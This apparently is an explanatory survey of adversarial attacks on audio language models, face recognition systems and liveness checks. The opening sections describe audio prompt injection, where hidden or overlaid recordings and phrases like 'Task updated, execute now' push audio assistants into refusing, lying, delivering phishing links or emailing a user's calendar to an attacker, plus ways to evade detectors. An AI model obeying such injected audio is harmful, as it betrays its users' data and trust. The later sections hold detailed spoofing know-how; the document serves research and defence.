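L_adv is large when the model is unlikely to give the chosen reply. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues averaged this term over 100 typed and spoken requests, then tested the recording on 100 others. On Voxtral Mini, recordings computed for a single pair of requests succeeded with new requests 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's aim. Recordings computed over many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time for every aim.

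L_att adds a penalty whenever the recording's share of the model's attention, averaged across the model, falls below 1.5%. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, the user's request drew attention away from the recording. Adding the penalty raised the success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points for recordings that Chen and colleagues had already trained over many requests.

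L_pen limits how conspicuous the alteration is. Added noise tends to sound like electronic hiss, so Chen and colleagues disguised the alteration as reverberation. They divided the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and passed each through a filter that started as the measured echo of a room. The search adjusted the filters, while L_pen kept the result close to the same recording with ordinary reverberation. The difference between the two had 1/1000 to 1/700 of the recording's power.

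That comparison leaves out the reverberation, which a listener who knows the original might notice. The study had no human listeners, so the word "imperceptible" in its title is based on computed measures of sound quality. Carlini and colleagues' "Call 911" command shows how easily researchers can misjudge what strangers will hear.

### Results on open models

Chen and colleagues used 15-second recordings to attack 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They had six aims: to make the model claim that it could not hear the audio, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, deliver a phishing link, adopt a strange persona or misuse a tool. For the first five aims, average success across all 13 models was between 84% and 94%. Only three models could use tools, and average success on those ranged from 79% for a chain of two calls, in which the model read the calendar and emailed its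 contents to the attacker, to 96% for a web search.

The chain of calls succeeded only 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, which often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email. SpeechGPT was the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding 15% to 42% of the time. It converts all sound into a vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker few ways to make a small change that matters. The small vocabulary is an accident of an older design, and other models with audio vocabularies of more than 16,300 tokens did not show this resistance.

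An attacker does not have to alter all of a long recording. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the attack made Google's small Gemma-3n model respond 97% of the time that it could not process the audio. The rate fell to 58% for a ten-minute clip, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. Computing the 15-second alteration took 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics processors, depending on the length of the clip.

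### From open models to commercial agents

A company that publishes a model may also sell access to the same model or a closely related one, so an attacker can use the open version as a ready-made surrogate. For each aim, Chen and colleagues took 50 attempts that had succeeded on an open model and repeated them on three commercial agents through the Microsoft Azure and Mistral APIs.

| Aim | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
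|---|---|---|---|
| *Open model used for the attack* | *Phi-4-Multimodal* | *Voxtral Mini* | *Voxtral Mini* |
| Claim not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Deliver a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The table includes only attacks that had already worked once, so it measures how well they transfer, and a newly made recording would succeed somewhat less often. Tool misuse still succeeded more than half the time on the first two agents, even though the attackers did not know what format these agents use to describe their tools to the model.

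AudioHijack succeeded less often on Voxtral Small than on Voxtral Mini for every aim, averaging 45% across the six rows compared with 72%. The two models share an audio encoder, but Small has a different adapter and a language model of 23 billion parameters, against under 4 billion for Mini. AudioHijack computes its alteration through the entire chain, so part of the alteration exploits how Mini's language model responds to the encoder's output, and that part does not work on Small. The loss matters most when the output must be exact. Success fell to 14% for phishing links but stayed at 65% for refusals, probably because a model can refuse in many ways, while a link with one wrong character is useless.

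An attacker could avoid this loss by targeting only the encoder. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed a single faint noise that made the encoder's output for any speech resemble its output for a chosen phrase, such as "unlock the door". They did not use the language model to compute it. When they added the noise to new recordings, the open model Qwen2-Audio transcribed them as exactly the chosen phrase in 72.8% to 92.6% of cases, averaged over the test collections. Like earlier attacks, this one makes the system mistranscribe speech. In principle, the same noise should work on any product with that encoder, but they tested only one model.

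Attacks computed on one encoder are less effective against products that use a different one. *SoundBreak* (2026) measured the similarity between an encoder's outputs before and after an alteration to the audio, where 1 means no change in direction. Similarity fell to 0.50 on the encoder used to compute the alteration, but only to between 0.62 and 0.75 on three others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack also does not transfer well between families of models. A company that keeps its encoder private therefore denies attackers a good surrogate, at least for this kind of attack.

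Chen and colleagues also sent their recordings as files and defined the agents' tools themselves. They did not test phones, smart speakers or finished apps, where playing the sound through a loudspeaker in a room might destroy the alteration, or the app might block the action. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, shifted the sound in time and added noise while computing the attack to help it survive playback, and found that such attacks can work through the air. They too had white-box access, to Qwen2-Audio, and counted an attack as successful when the model wrote a command such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events", although no calendar was connected.

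### Speaking over the user

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can attack it by playing an instruction while the user is talking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models with simulated tools. They disguised spoken instructions in ten ways and began them with phrases such as "Task updated, execute now", so that the model would treat them as replacing the user's request. The attack succeeded 69.1% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 49.6% on GPT-4o-audio, neither of which has published parameters. Across all models, instructions in a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 6% for whispered ones.

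Liu and colleagues suggest that better perception makes a model more vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the attacker in only 27% of cases, but it carried out only 42% of the user's requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. The relationship is loose, though, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash carried out as many ordinary requests as Gemini 3 Pro but followed the attacker much less often, in 45% of cases.

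These figures come from audio that Liu and colleagues mixed on a computer. In a physical test from half a metre away, attacks succeeded on average 69% of the time with the loudspeaker facing the device and 28% with it turned 90 degrees. They also attacked a Doubao AI phone while 20 volunteers from their laboratory asked it about the weather and a travel route. Ultrasonic commands, the method of DolphinAttack (2017), succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker. The DolphinAttack method therefore still works on at least one newer device, and a single command can now trigger a series of actions across several apps.

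### Detecting an injected instruction

The easiest defence is to warn the model in its prompt. Chen and colleagues did this by explaining the attack and giving one harmless example and one hijacked one. On Voxtral Mini, the warning lowered the attack's success by less than seven percentage points, except for refusals and phishing links. They also tried self-checking, in which the model compares its reply with the user's request and reports any sign of an injected instruction. Self-checking detected 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. It almost never caught false refusals or false claims that the model couldn't hear, because an assistant might give either reply without any attack.

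Distorting the sound had worked against some hidden commands, but here four kinds of distortion, including filtering and resampling, barely separated altered recordings from harmless ones. This is probably because they do not remove the reverberation that carries the attack. Masking some of the audio tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed worked better. But when Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that missed attacks and false alarms occurred at the same rate, that rate was still 21% to 36%.

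The best detector looked for the effect of L_att on the model's attention. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the difference between attention to the recording and attention to the user's request. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. They then adapted the attack to evade the detector by lowering the attention floor from 1.5% to 1%. The detector caught only 69% of these attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who has only API access to the model cannot add it.

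For instructions played over the user's voice, Liu and colleagues built a different defence. It separates the overlapping sounds, checks whether they come from different speakers, and blocks the request if the second voice says something meaningful. This cut the success rate of foreign-language instructions from 72% to 29% and of ultrasonic instructions from 82% to 34%. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless requests with public station noise in the background, but it raised 70 on 200 requests with office meeting noise, where other people are also talking. A clone of the user's voice could defeat the check. AudioHijack would probably pass it too, since it adds no second voice.

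### The vendors' replies and limits on tools

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral before publication. Microsoft later gave a statement to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Christian reproduced in *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can...*. Microsoft thanked the researchers and described the tests as "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that, in practice, models are often part of larger applications, and that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection. Mistral did not respond to the magazine. Liu and colleagues informed the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, but do not say that either team confirmed or fixed the problem.

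In its statement, Microsoft describes the tests accurately but announces no change to the model and leaves the extra protection to developers. David C also puts the main protection outside the model. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant summarising a stranger's podcast would then have no access to the user's email or calendar, so an attacker who hijacked its reply could not use it to send anything. Ordinary software has to enforce the restriction, because an attack that takes over the model's reply can also override a rule in its prompt. Limiting the model's tools does not prevent an attacker from putting a falsehood or a phishing link in the reply itself.

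## Can glasses or a patch make face recognition see someone else?

A face recognition system usually takes its own picture, so an attacker controls only what is in front of the camera. Researchers have therefore computed patterns that a person can wear or hold, such as coloured glasses frames, a forehead patch or an image on a phone screen. Some of these made a system mistake the wearer for a specific other person, and a few worked on phones and cameras that anyone can buy.

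### How a system compares faces

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes how a system processes a face. Software first aligns the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then converts the result into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. The system scores how similar this vector is to one it stored when the person enrolled. A phone compares the face only with its owner's, while a camera looking for anyone on a list compares it with every entry.

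A common measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, write like this:

> J(a, b) = ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ / (‖f(a)‖ · ‖f(b)‖)

Here f(a) and f(b) are the vectors for pictures a and b. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real vectors have a hundred numbers or more. For the shorter vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity J is 0.96. The system declares a match if J is above its threshold.

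Other systems give each person on a fixed list a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and the system names the most probable person. Without a threshold for that probability, it names someone on the list even when the face is a stranger's. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues call this design closed-set and the comparison of vectors open-set.

An attacker who wants to avoid being recognised (dodging) has to push the similarity to their own stored picture below the system's threshold. An attacker who wants to be taken for a chosen person (impersonation) has to push the similarity to that person's picture above it. Dodging could help someone who is on a watch list or objects to being tracked, but it will not open another person's phone. Hiding the face may not work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, point out that some gates open only after the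 camera has found a face and established that it is not on a blocklist.

### Glasses for 22 cents

The best-known attack of this kind comes from *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition models whose internals they knew. They first altered digital pictures, where they could change any pixel of the face. This worked every time, with changes that averaged only 1.7 per pixel, but nobody could wear such a pattern. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the changes. They therefore made much stronger changes in a smaller area, the front of a pair of glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture, and glasses don't look odd on a person.

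To impersonate a target, they looked for the frame colours r that minimise this sum:

> Σ softmaxloss(f(x + r), c_t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

In the first term, x is a photograph of the attacker, x + r is the same photograph with the coloured frames drawn on, and c_t is the target. The loss is large when the model gives the target a low probability. The sum runs over a set of photographs because a pattern fitted to only one might stop working if the wearer smiled or turned slightly. For the same reason, the search repeatedly moved the frames by up to three pixels and tilted them by up to four degrees.

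TV stands for total variation, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

> TV(r) = Σ √((r_i,j − r_i+1,j)² + (r_i,j − r_i,j+1)²)

A camera can't reliably capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so the search favours patterns with gradual colour changes. These patterns also look more natural.

NPS is the non-printability score. An inkjet printer cannot produce every colour that a screen can, so Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and picked 30 colours to represent the printer's range. For each pixel, the score multiplies the distances between its colour and all 30, so the product is close to zero if the pixel is near any of them. The weights κ₁ and κ₂, which they set to 0.15 and 0.25, determine how much smoothness and printability count relative to fooling the model. For dodging, the first term changes so that the search lowers the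 probability of the wearer's own identity.

With about 30 photographs, the search could take 4.4 hours on a laptop. The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The researchers had trained two models for the test, one to recognize ten people and one to recognize 143, and both groups included the three wearers. Each percentage below is a share of the photographs from one session.

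| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Target of impersonation | Success without threshold | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | First author | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
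| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Without a threshold, the third author passes as Milla Jovovich whenever the model assigns Jovovich a higher probability than each of the nine other people it can recognize. With a threshold of 0.85, her probability must also exceed that value. It averaged 0.78, so the success rate dropped from 87.87% to 48.48%. When the first author impersonated Clive Owen, the average was only 0.33, and the threshold stopped the attack completely. The threshold made no difference when the third author impersonated John Malkovich, whose probability averaged 0.99.

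A threshold also turns away legitimate users. At 0.85, the ten-person model accepted 92.31% of genuine faces and rejected every impostor who wasn't trying to deceive it. At 0.90, the larger model accepted 92.01% of genuine faces and 0.4% of these impostors. When the researchers tried to reduce the 0.4% to zero, the model accepted only 41.42% of genuine faces, so an operator could not simply raise the threshold until the glasses stopped working.

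The decimals in the table are more precise than the experiment justifies. The Jovovich figures are consistent with 29 and 16 photographs out of 33, all of one man wearing one pair of glasses in one session. A safer summary is that four of the six impersonations still succeeded about half the time or more with a threshold. Against the smaller model, none of the first author's photographs in the ordinary frames achieved dodging, perhaps because he was the only person who wore glasses in its training pictures. His results for that model come from bigger frames that covered 10% of the picture.

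### The separate test on Face++

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service, without knowing its internals. They uploaded photographs of the same ten people, which the service used to train a model. For every picture they sent, Face++ returned the three most likely names, each with a confidence score.

To search with only three names and scores, they used particle swarm optimisation, a method loosely modelled on a flock of birds. They drew 25 pairs of glasses with random colours on the attacker's photograph, sent all 25 pictures to Face++ and rated each pair like this:

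> rank of target × (highest score ÷ target's score)

If the target comes second with a score of 30 and the top name has 60, the rating is 2 × 60/30 = 4. Once the target comes first, the rating is 1, the lowest possible. After each round, the method shifted the colours of every pair of glasses towards the best version of that pair so far and the best pair in the whole group, with some randomness, and queried the service again.

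This gives no guidance if the target is not among the three names, because every pair then gets the same bad rating. In that case, the researchers first tried to impersonate whoever was second on the list. They hoped the altered picture would bring new names into the top three, and they moved from one person to the next until the target appeared.

The researchers tried four pairs of attacker and target, two chosen at random and two chosen because the target was not among the top three matches at the start. They ran each pair three times, and all 12 runs succeeded. The average number of queries per pair ranged from 25 to 134, well below the 50,000 free queries Face++ allowed each month.

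The researchers tested Face++ only on image files with glasses edited in. When people wore the glasses, they were trying to fool the researchers' own models, with full knowledge of how those models worked. Some press reports confused the two experiments. Motherboard reported a 90% success rate against Face++, and Identity Week wrote that two wearers had tricked it about 90% of the time. That figure probably comes from the 87.87% and 88% in the table, which are results for the ten-person model. Biometric Update correctly reported 100% success on edited pictures and warned that real glasses might do worse.

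### Generated patterns

The 2016 frames had blotchy colours that few people would choose. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried to make the patterns look like normal eyewear. They trained one neural network to generate frame patterns and another to tell these apart from 16,680 images based on real designs. The generator had to fool both the second network and a face recognition model.

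Three of the researchers again wore the resulting glasses, this time against four models, and the team evaluated about 75 video frames per attack. Dodging succeeded in 96.5% of frames on average, compared with 66.57% when the team repeated the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in 69.7% on average, compared with 30.66% for the 2016 method.

The impersonation figure leaves out failed targets. When a target did not work, the researchers picked another at random, and they went through 22 targets to get the 12 successes they averaged. One of these was an impersonation of Daniel Radcliffe that worked in 3% of frames. With thresholds, the average over the 12 falls to 39%, and three never succeed. The comparison with the 2016 method may also be unfair, because the published results for that method cover only the targets on which the new method had worked.

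Worn glasses transferred poorly from one model to another. None of the frames that dodged the models built on OpenFace, a compact open network, also dodged those built on VGG, a much larger one. Of the frames that dodged the VGG models, 7% to 18% also dodged the OpenFace models.

Tong and colleagues simulated the glasses attack on five models, including VGGFace, the network on which the 2016 models were built. An attacker with full knowledge of a closed-set model succeeded at dodging 98% to 100% of the time, while one with no knowledge succeeded 3% to 23% of the time. Knowing how the network was built helped much more than knowing its training data. An attacker with no knowledge succeeded more often against two open-set models, 54% and 79% of the time. This may be because an open-set system rejects anyone whose similarity drops below a strict threshold, so the glasses only have to make the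 wearer look less like their stored picture.

### Phones and commercial systems

These attacks can transfer to real products, though. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), a projector cast a computed pattern onto the attacker's face. Using this method, 15 of 25 people passed as the actor Rowan Atkinson on a commercial system whose internals the researchers did not know.

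RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University, also used glasses. Kang (2021) reported in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that RealAI's team needed only a photograph of the phone's owner. They computed a pattern for the area around the eyes, printed it, cut it out and stuck it on a frame. They tried 20 phones and unlocked 19 within 15 minutes. The 19 were Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands, from cheap models to a flagship released the month before.

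This attack used worn glasses to impersonate someone on phones that people actually use, which the 2016 experiments had not attempted. The evidence is weaker than a paper would provide, because the 15-minute figure doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. A phone that accepts the wrong face once in fifty attempts is much harder to exploit than one that accepts it every second time.

The exception was an iPhone 11, probably because iPhones also measure the depth of a face. Yang and colleagues show that a flat printed pattern can fool an ordinary camera but still be detectable in a depth or infrared image. They instead 3D-printed their patterns in the shape of part of a face, and report that these misled two phones and two door-entry systems. Such patterns are similar to the masks that liveness checks are meant to catch.

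### A patch on the forehead

Two recent attacks aim only at dodging. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch using only similarity scores. Their program starts with a blank patch, tries 32 random blurry spots, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. The patch was effective after about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, a widely used open model that they ran themselves. At three queries a second, roughly the limit they cite for the commercial service Face++, that many queries would take just under an hour.

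Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers filmed each person for a minute under room lighting and a minute in daylight. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the light and on the set of other faces in the database. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

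It is strange that the patch worked better on the model it was not made for. The digital tests suggest why.

| What covered the forehead | ArcFace fooled | FaceNet fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Someone else's forehead, without any computed pattern, fooled FaceNet in most cases. The high figures for FaceNet therefore largely reflect how badly it handles a changed forehead, and are only partly evidence of transfer. On ArcFace, nearly all of the effect came from the computed pattern.

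Whether 63% to 72% is enough depends on how the system uses its frames. A surveillance camera captures a passer-by in many frames, and if a single match raises an alarm, a wearer whom the system recognises in a third of them will still set it off. An impersonator at a door, however, may need the system to misidentify only one frame, as long as it allows repeated attempts.

### A pattern on a phone screen

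For the other attack, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed patches on a smartphone instead of printing them. The user held the phone near the mouth. They computed each patch for one person from a photograph, using three open models together as surrogates to improve transfer to other models. Their server took between ten minutes and an hour to return a set of patches.

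Five volunteers tested the patch, displayed on a phone, against a commercial face recognition camera in which they were already enrolled. The camera misidentified them in 56% of trials with one version of the patch and 48% with another. Three older designs, shown on the same kind of screen, caused misidentification in 24% to 28% of trials. Covering the mouth with the phone does not alone explain the errors, because the camera still detected a face, and a black, white or random screen did not have the same effect.

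All five success rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests a sample of only 25 results per method. If so, the two versions differ by two results, 14 against 12. The difference matters for the design because the 48% version leaves out the smoothness term that the 2016 glasses needed. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a screen makes this term unnecessary, but the version that kept it did at least as well on the camera and better on Face++.

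They report only similarity scores for Face++ itself. The new patches lowered the similarity between a clean and a patched picture to 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the older designs. This improvement is small, and without the service's threshold it does not show that Face++ would have failed to recognise anyone. They told the camera's manufacturer about their findings but did not test any defences.

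### Would a guard notice?

The most obvious objection to the glasses is that people can see them. Perala (2016) argued that they might fool a fully automatic system, but that an officer checking passports would never mistake the man wearing them for an actress. That is surely right, and it limits impersonation to places where nobody is watching, such as phones, unattended doors and many payment and login checks. A human guard is less of a problem for dodging, because the wearer only has to avoid seeming odd in colourful glasses.

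In 2016, Sharif and colleagues had no evidence on how odd their glasses looked. For the 2018 paper, they asked 353 people to judge whether frame patterns were real designs or generated by an algorithm. Participants judged the least conspicuous 30% of the generated patterns to be real as often as the top half of the real ones. But they saw flat pictures of frames, all the same shape, rather than a person wearing them. A guard would see the glasses on a face, and might also question why someone is holding a phone in front of their mouth.

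Wang and colleagues avoid visible patterns by hiding a small infrared laser in the glasses and pointing it at the camera, which picks up light that people cannot see. In one test with a database of 1,000 people, all 15 attackers passed as at least one of them. Passing as a chosen person was much harder. When the 15 attackers tried 190 laser settings for each of five random targets, the best success rate was 0.77%, and for two of the targets, no attacker succeeded. Wang and colleagues therefore use simulations to find promising settings and pairs of attacker and target in advance. An attacker who just wants to get through a door might not care whose name the system logs, so a large database helps the attacker.

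### Small samples and newer models

All these experiments involve few people. Yang and colleagues list between 3 and 30 physical tests for each of seven earlier attacks, and 50 for their own. The wearers were often the researchers themselves, who knew how to stand. Tests like these can prove that an attack can work, but they are too limited to estimate how often it would work for a random person in the street. *Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026) adds that glasses and patches are sensitive to how the camera captures them, and that ordinary users would struggle to make good enough copies.

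Face recognition models have improved a great deal since 2016, but they can still be fooled. In Tong and colleagues' simulations, the 2016 method fooled three versions of ArcFace, a design from 2019, at least 98% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) used a sheet of glass to reflect a target's face from a tablet over another face shown on a laptop. All five open models tested accepted some of the resulting images as the target, but the study did not test live people. Not knowing the model does hold attackers back. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) still describes transfer to unknown commercial systems, without queries, as a central challenge.

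Training a model on attacks gives limited protection. For their 2018 paper, Sharif and colleagues built a detector that made no mistakes on a test set of altered pictures. When they generated glasses to fool both the detector and the face recognition model, the attacks succeeded about as often as they had without the detector. Tong and colleagues retrained their five models on faces partly covered by computed rectangles, a defence that had worked well against glasses on VGGFace. Patterned face masks, which the training had not included, still fooled four of the five more than 70% of the time.

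## How are checks for a live face defeated?

A bank that opens accounts remotely usually asks for a selfie and compares it with the photograph on the customer's identity document. Comparison alone would accept someone who held a picture of the customer up to the camera, because the face would match. Pictures of most people are easy to find, and people can't change their faces as they would a leaked password. The bank therefore adds a liveness check. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, quotes Denning's 2001 rule: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts."

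*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the combined check with two functions, which amount to this rule:

> accept if FV(x₁, x₂) = Verified and LD(V) = Detected

Face verification (FV) compares the faces in two pictures, and liveness detection (LD) checks whether a video shows a living person. A photograph of the customer passes FV but should fail LD, while the attacker's own face passes LD but should fail FV. A deepfake, a video in which software has altered or generated a face, can pass both because it combines the customer's features with a living person's movements.

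Commercial services offer four main kinds of liveness check. A single-image check looks for signs of a printed photo or a screen in one picture, and a silent-video check examines a short clip. A spoken-digit check requires the user to read out random numbers, and a movement check requires them to blink, nod or turn their head on request. Vendors call a check active if the user has to do something and passive if not. Random requests in active checks should stop an attacker from submitting a video prepared in advance.

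### Deepfakes against commercial services

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic test of commercial liveness services. The researchers built a tool called LiveBugger and used it to test the services of six large Chinese vendors, which the paper identifies only by codes such as BD and CW. The attacker had one photograph of the victim and no knowledge of the services' internals.

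LiveBugger first sent probe videos to find out what each service checked. For example, a service that accepted videos with scrambled frames as often as the originals did not check whether movement was continuous. None of the services that requested movements checked this. BD advertised a check that the user's lips matched the digits, but it accepted videos in which the lips did not move.

The researchers then made fakes with six methods. Some put the victim's face onto a video of another person (face swapping), and others animated the victim's photograph with another person's movements (reenactment). A fake succeeded only if it passed the liveness check, the deepfake detector (if there was one) and the face comparison.

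| Kind of check | Services tested | Highest success rates of deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | 5 | 56% on TC, 78% on BD, over 95% on CW and iFT |
| Silent video | 5 | Over 40% on every service, over 90% on CW |
| Spoken digits | 4 | Over 60% on BD, about 60% on CW |
| Requested movements | 2 | About 80% on HW |

Ordinary replays of a face did far worse. On BD and TC, they succeeded between 0% and 4.9% of the time, so these services were good at blocking the attack they were designed to stop.

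The random requests added little protection, because a deepfake copies the movements of a real person, who can do what the service asks. BD judged the face and the voice separately, so a fake video with a synthetic voice reading the right digits could pass. CW compared the lips with the digits, and every fake with the wrong lip movements failed. But when the researchers recorded a new source video with the right movements, about 60% of the fakes passed. Longer requests did not help on HW, where fakes passed about 80% of the time whether the service asked for one movement or four.

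Only BD and TC had deepfake detection. It stopped some methods completely. Fakes made with ICface, for example, passed BD's liveness check nearly every time, but none got past its detector. With the best face-swapping method, FaceShifter, about 60% of fakes passed the same detector, compared with only 37% of genuine videos. The comparison depends on the videos used. The researchers built the fakes from just five source videos and took the genuine ones from a research collection, and customers who follow on-screen instructions would probably pass more often. Even so, the detector did not reliably tell FaceShifter's fakes from genuine videos in this test.

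An attacker can also improve a fake in stages. Li and colleagues first altered the victim's photograph until it passed a single-image check, then animated it with a model trained to make its output hard to distinguish from real video. This raised the success rate from 22% to 92% on BD, but only from 5% to 20% on TC.

Services outside China had similar weaknesses. Deepfakes passed a French vendor's single-image check 90% of the time and a Korean vendor's 52% of the time. A German service had passed laboratory tests with two levels of presentation attack, yet it accepted 84% of deepfakes in silent videos and 82% in videos with movements.

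Most of these tests sent files directly to a service. To test finished products, Li and colleagues replaced the camera feed of four Chinese apps, including those of an airline, an insurer and a city government, and tried to pass as consenting volunteers. They got past the liveness check in all four, though they tested each app with only five volunteers. Three of the vendors' four demonstration apps were also vulnerable. The fourth checked whether movement was continuous. A specially recorded source video lowered its attack confidence score from 0.99 to about 0.5, its threshold, but did not reliably get through.

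According to Li and colleagues, the vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced a project on deepfake detection. Ann-Kathrin Freiberg of the biometrics company BioID was less worried, suggesting in a talk that existing liveness checks usually catch deepfakes as video replays, as described in Biometric Update's *Academic deepfake research paper suggests liveness detection vulnerable*. Her view can be consistent with the findings, because LiveBugger submitted files or replaced the camera feed, so there was no screen to detect.

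### When the server trusts the phone

Many apps get their face check from a specialist company, as a ready-made library that runs at least partly on the phone. In *The Living Dead*, a talk at the 2023 Black Hat security conference, Wang, Luo and Lau examined 18 of these libraries and found an insecure design or implementation in 11. *Living a Lie* (2024), from the same laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, examined 18,096 apps and found 802 that used a library the researchers recognised. The weaknesses affected about 40% of these 802 apps, which together had more than 100 million downloads.

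The attacks needed a photograph of the victim but no deepfake. Uploading a whole video is slow on a weak signal, so in the most popular design the phone runs the liveness check and sends the result, with a few pictures, to a server that compares the face. The phone belongs to the attacker, who can change what the app does. If the server relies on the phone's result, the attacker can falsely report that the check succeeded.

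Some libraries let the phone decide which movements to request or how strictly to judge them. Others did not tie the result to the image that had passed the check, so an attacker could pass with their own face and then substitute the victim's. Encrypting the result did not necessarily help, because the attacker could make the change before the phone encrypted anything.

In such a system, the bank can let an attacker in even when the model judges every face correctly. Having the server choose the request and examine the video removes this weakness, but feed injection remains possible. A second check on the server may not catch it. In some services this check looked for signs that someone had photographed a print or a screen, but an attacker who submits the original image file leaves no such signs. Wang, Luo and Lau blamed both the suppliers, who offered insecure options, and the companies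 that built those options into apps.

An attacker can also pass the liveness check with their own face and instead fool the system that compares that face with a photo. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes synthetic portraits that look like someone else but that a face recognition system matches to the attacker. The researchers generated the portraits using queries to Amazon's face comparison service and used them as profile pictures on dating apps. They then showed their own live faces to the apps' cameras and received verification badges. Other users would therefore think that the verified person looked like the portrait.

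### Screens, masks and reflections

The US Department of Homeland Security has twice tested commercial liveness checks, both with paid or volunteer users and with presentation attacks. Vendors took part anonymously, though some later identified their entries. In the first round, 660 people tried 21 systems, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the worst system missed 88% of screens and printouts, while the median system missed 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

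The median active system accepted legitimate users 85% of the time, and the worst accepted them 41% of the time. Active systems made errors with 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over.

The next round, in 2025, involved 645 volunteers and three phone models. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the attacks ranged from printouts and screen replays to masks, cut-out photographs and methods that required special hardware. Only two of the 18 systems met every minimum standard for security and usability.

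| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes another active system that stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, one percentage point above the limit. Of the 12 passive systems, only Paravision's met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Paravision says the next-best passive system had an error rate eight times as high, which would be about 14%. Active checks are therefore not safer in every product, contrary to the usual expectation.

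A bank cannot learn from either round how well a system stops an injected deepfake. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department was extending its tests to target deepfakes explicitly.

In the Ghost Attack of October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka used a sheet of glass to reflect one face over another, partly to defeat liveness checks. When the attack was at full strength, 79.5% to 94.5% of its video frames passed three liveness models, one from an open-source package and two that the researchers had trained themselves.

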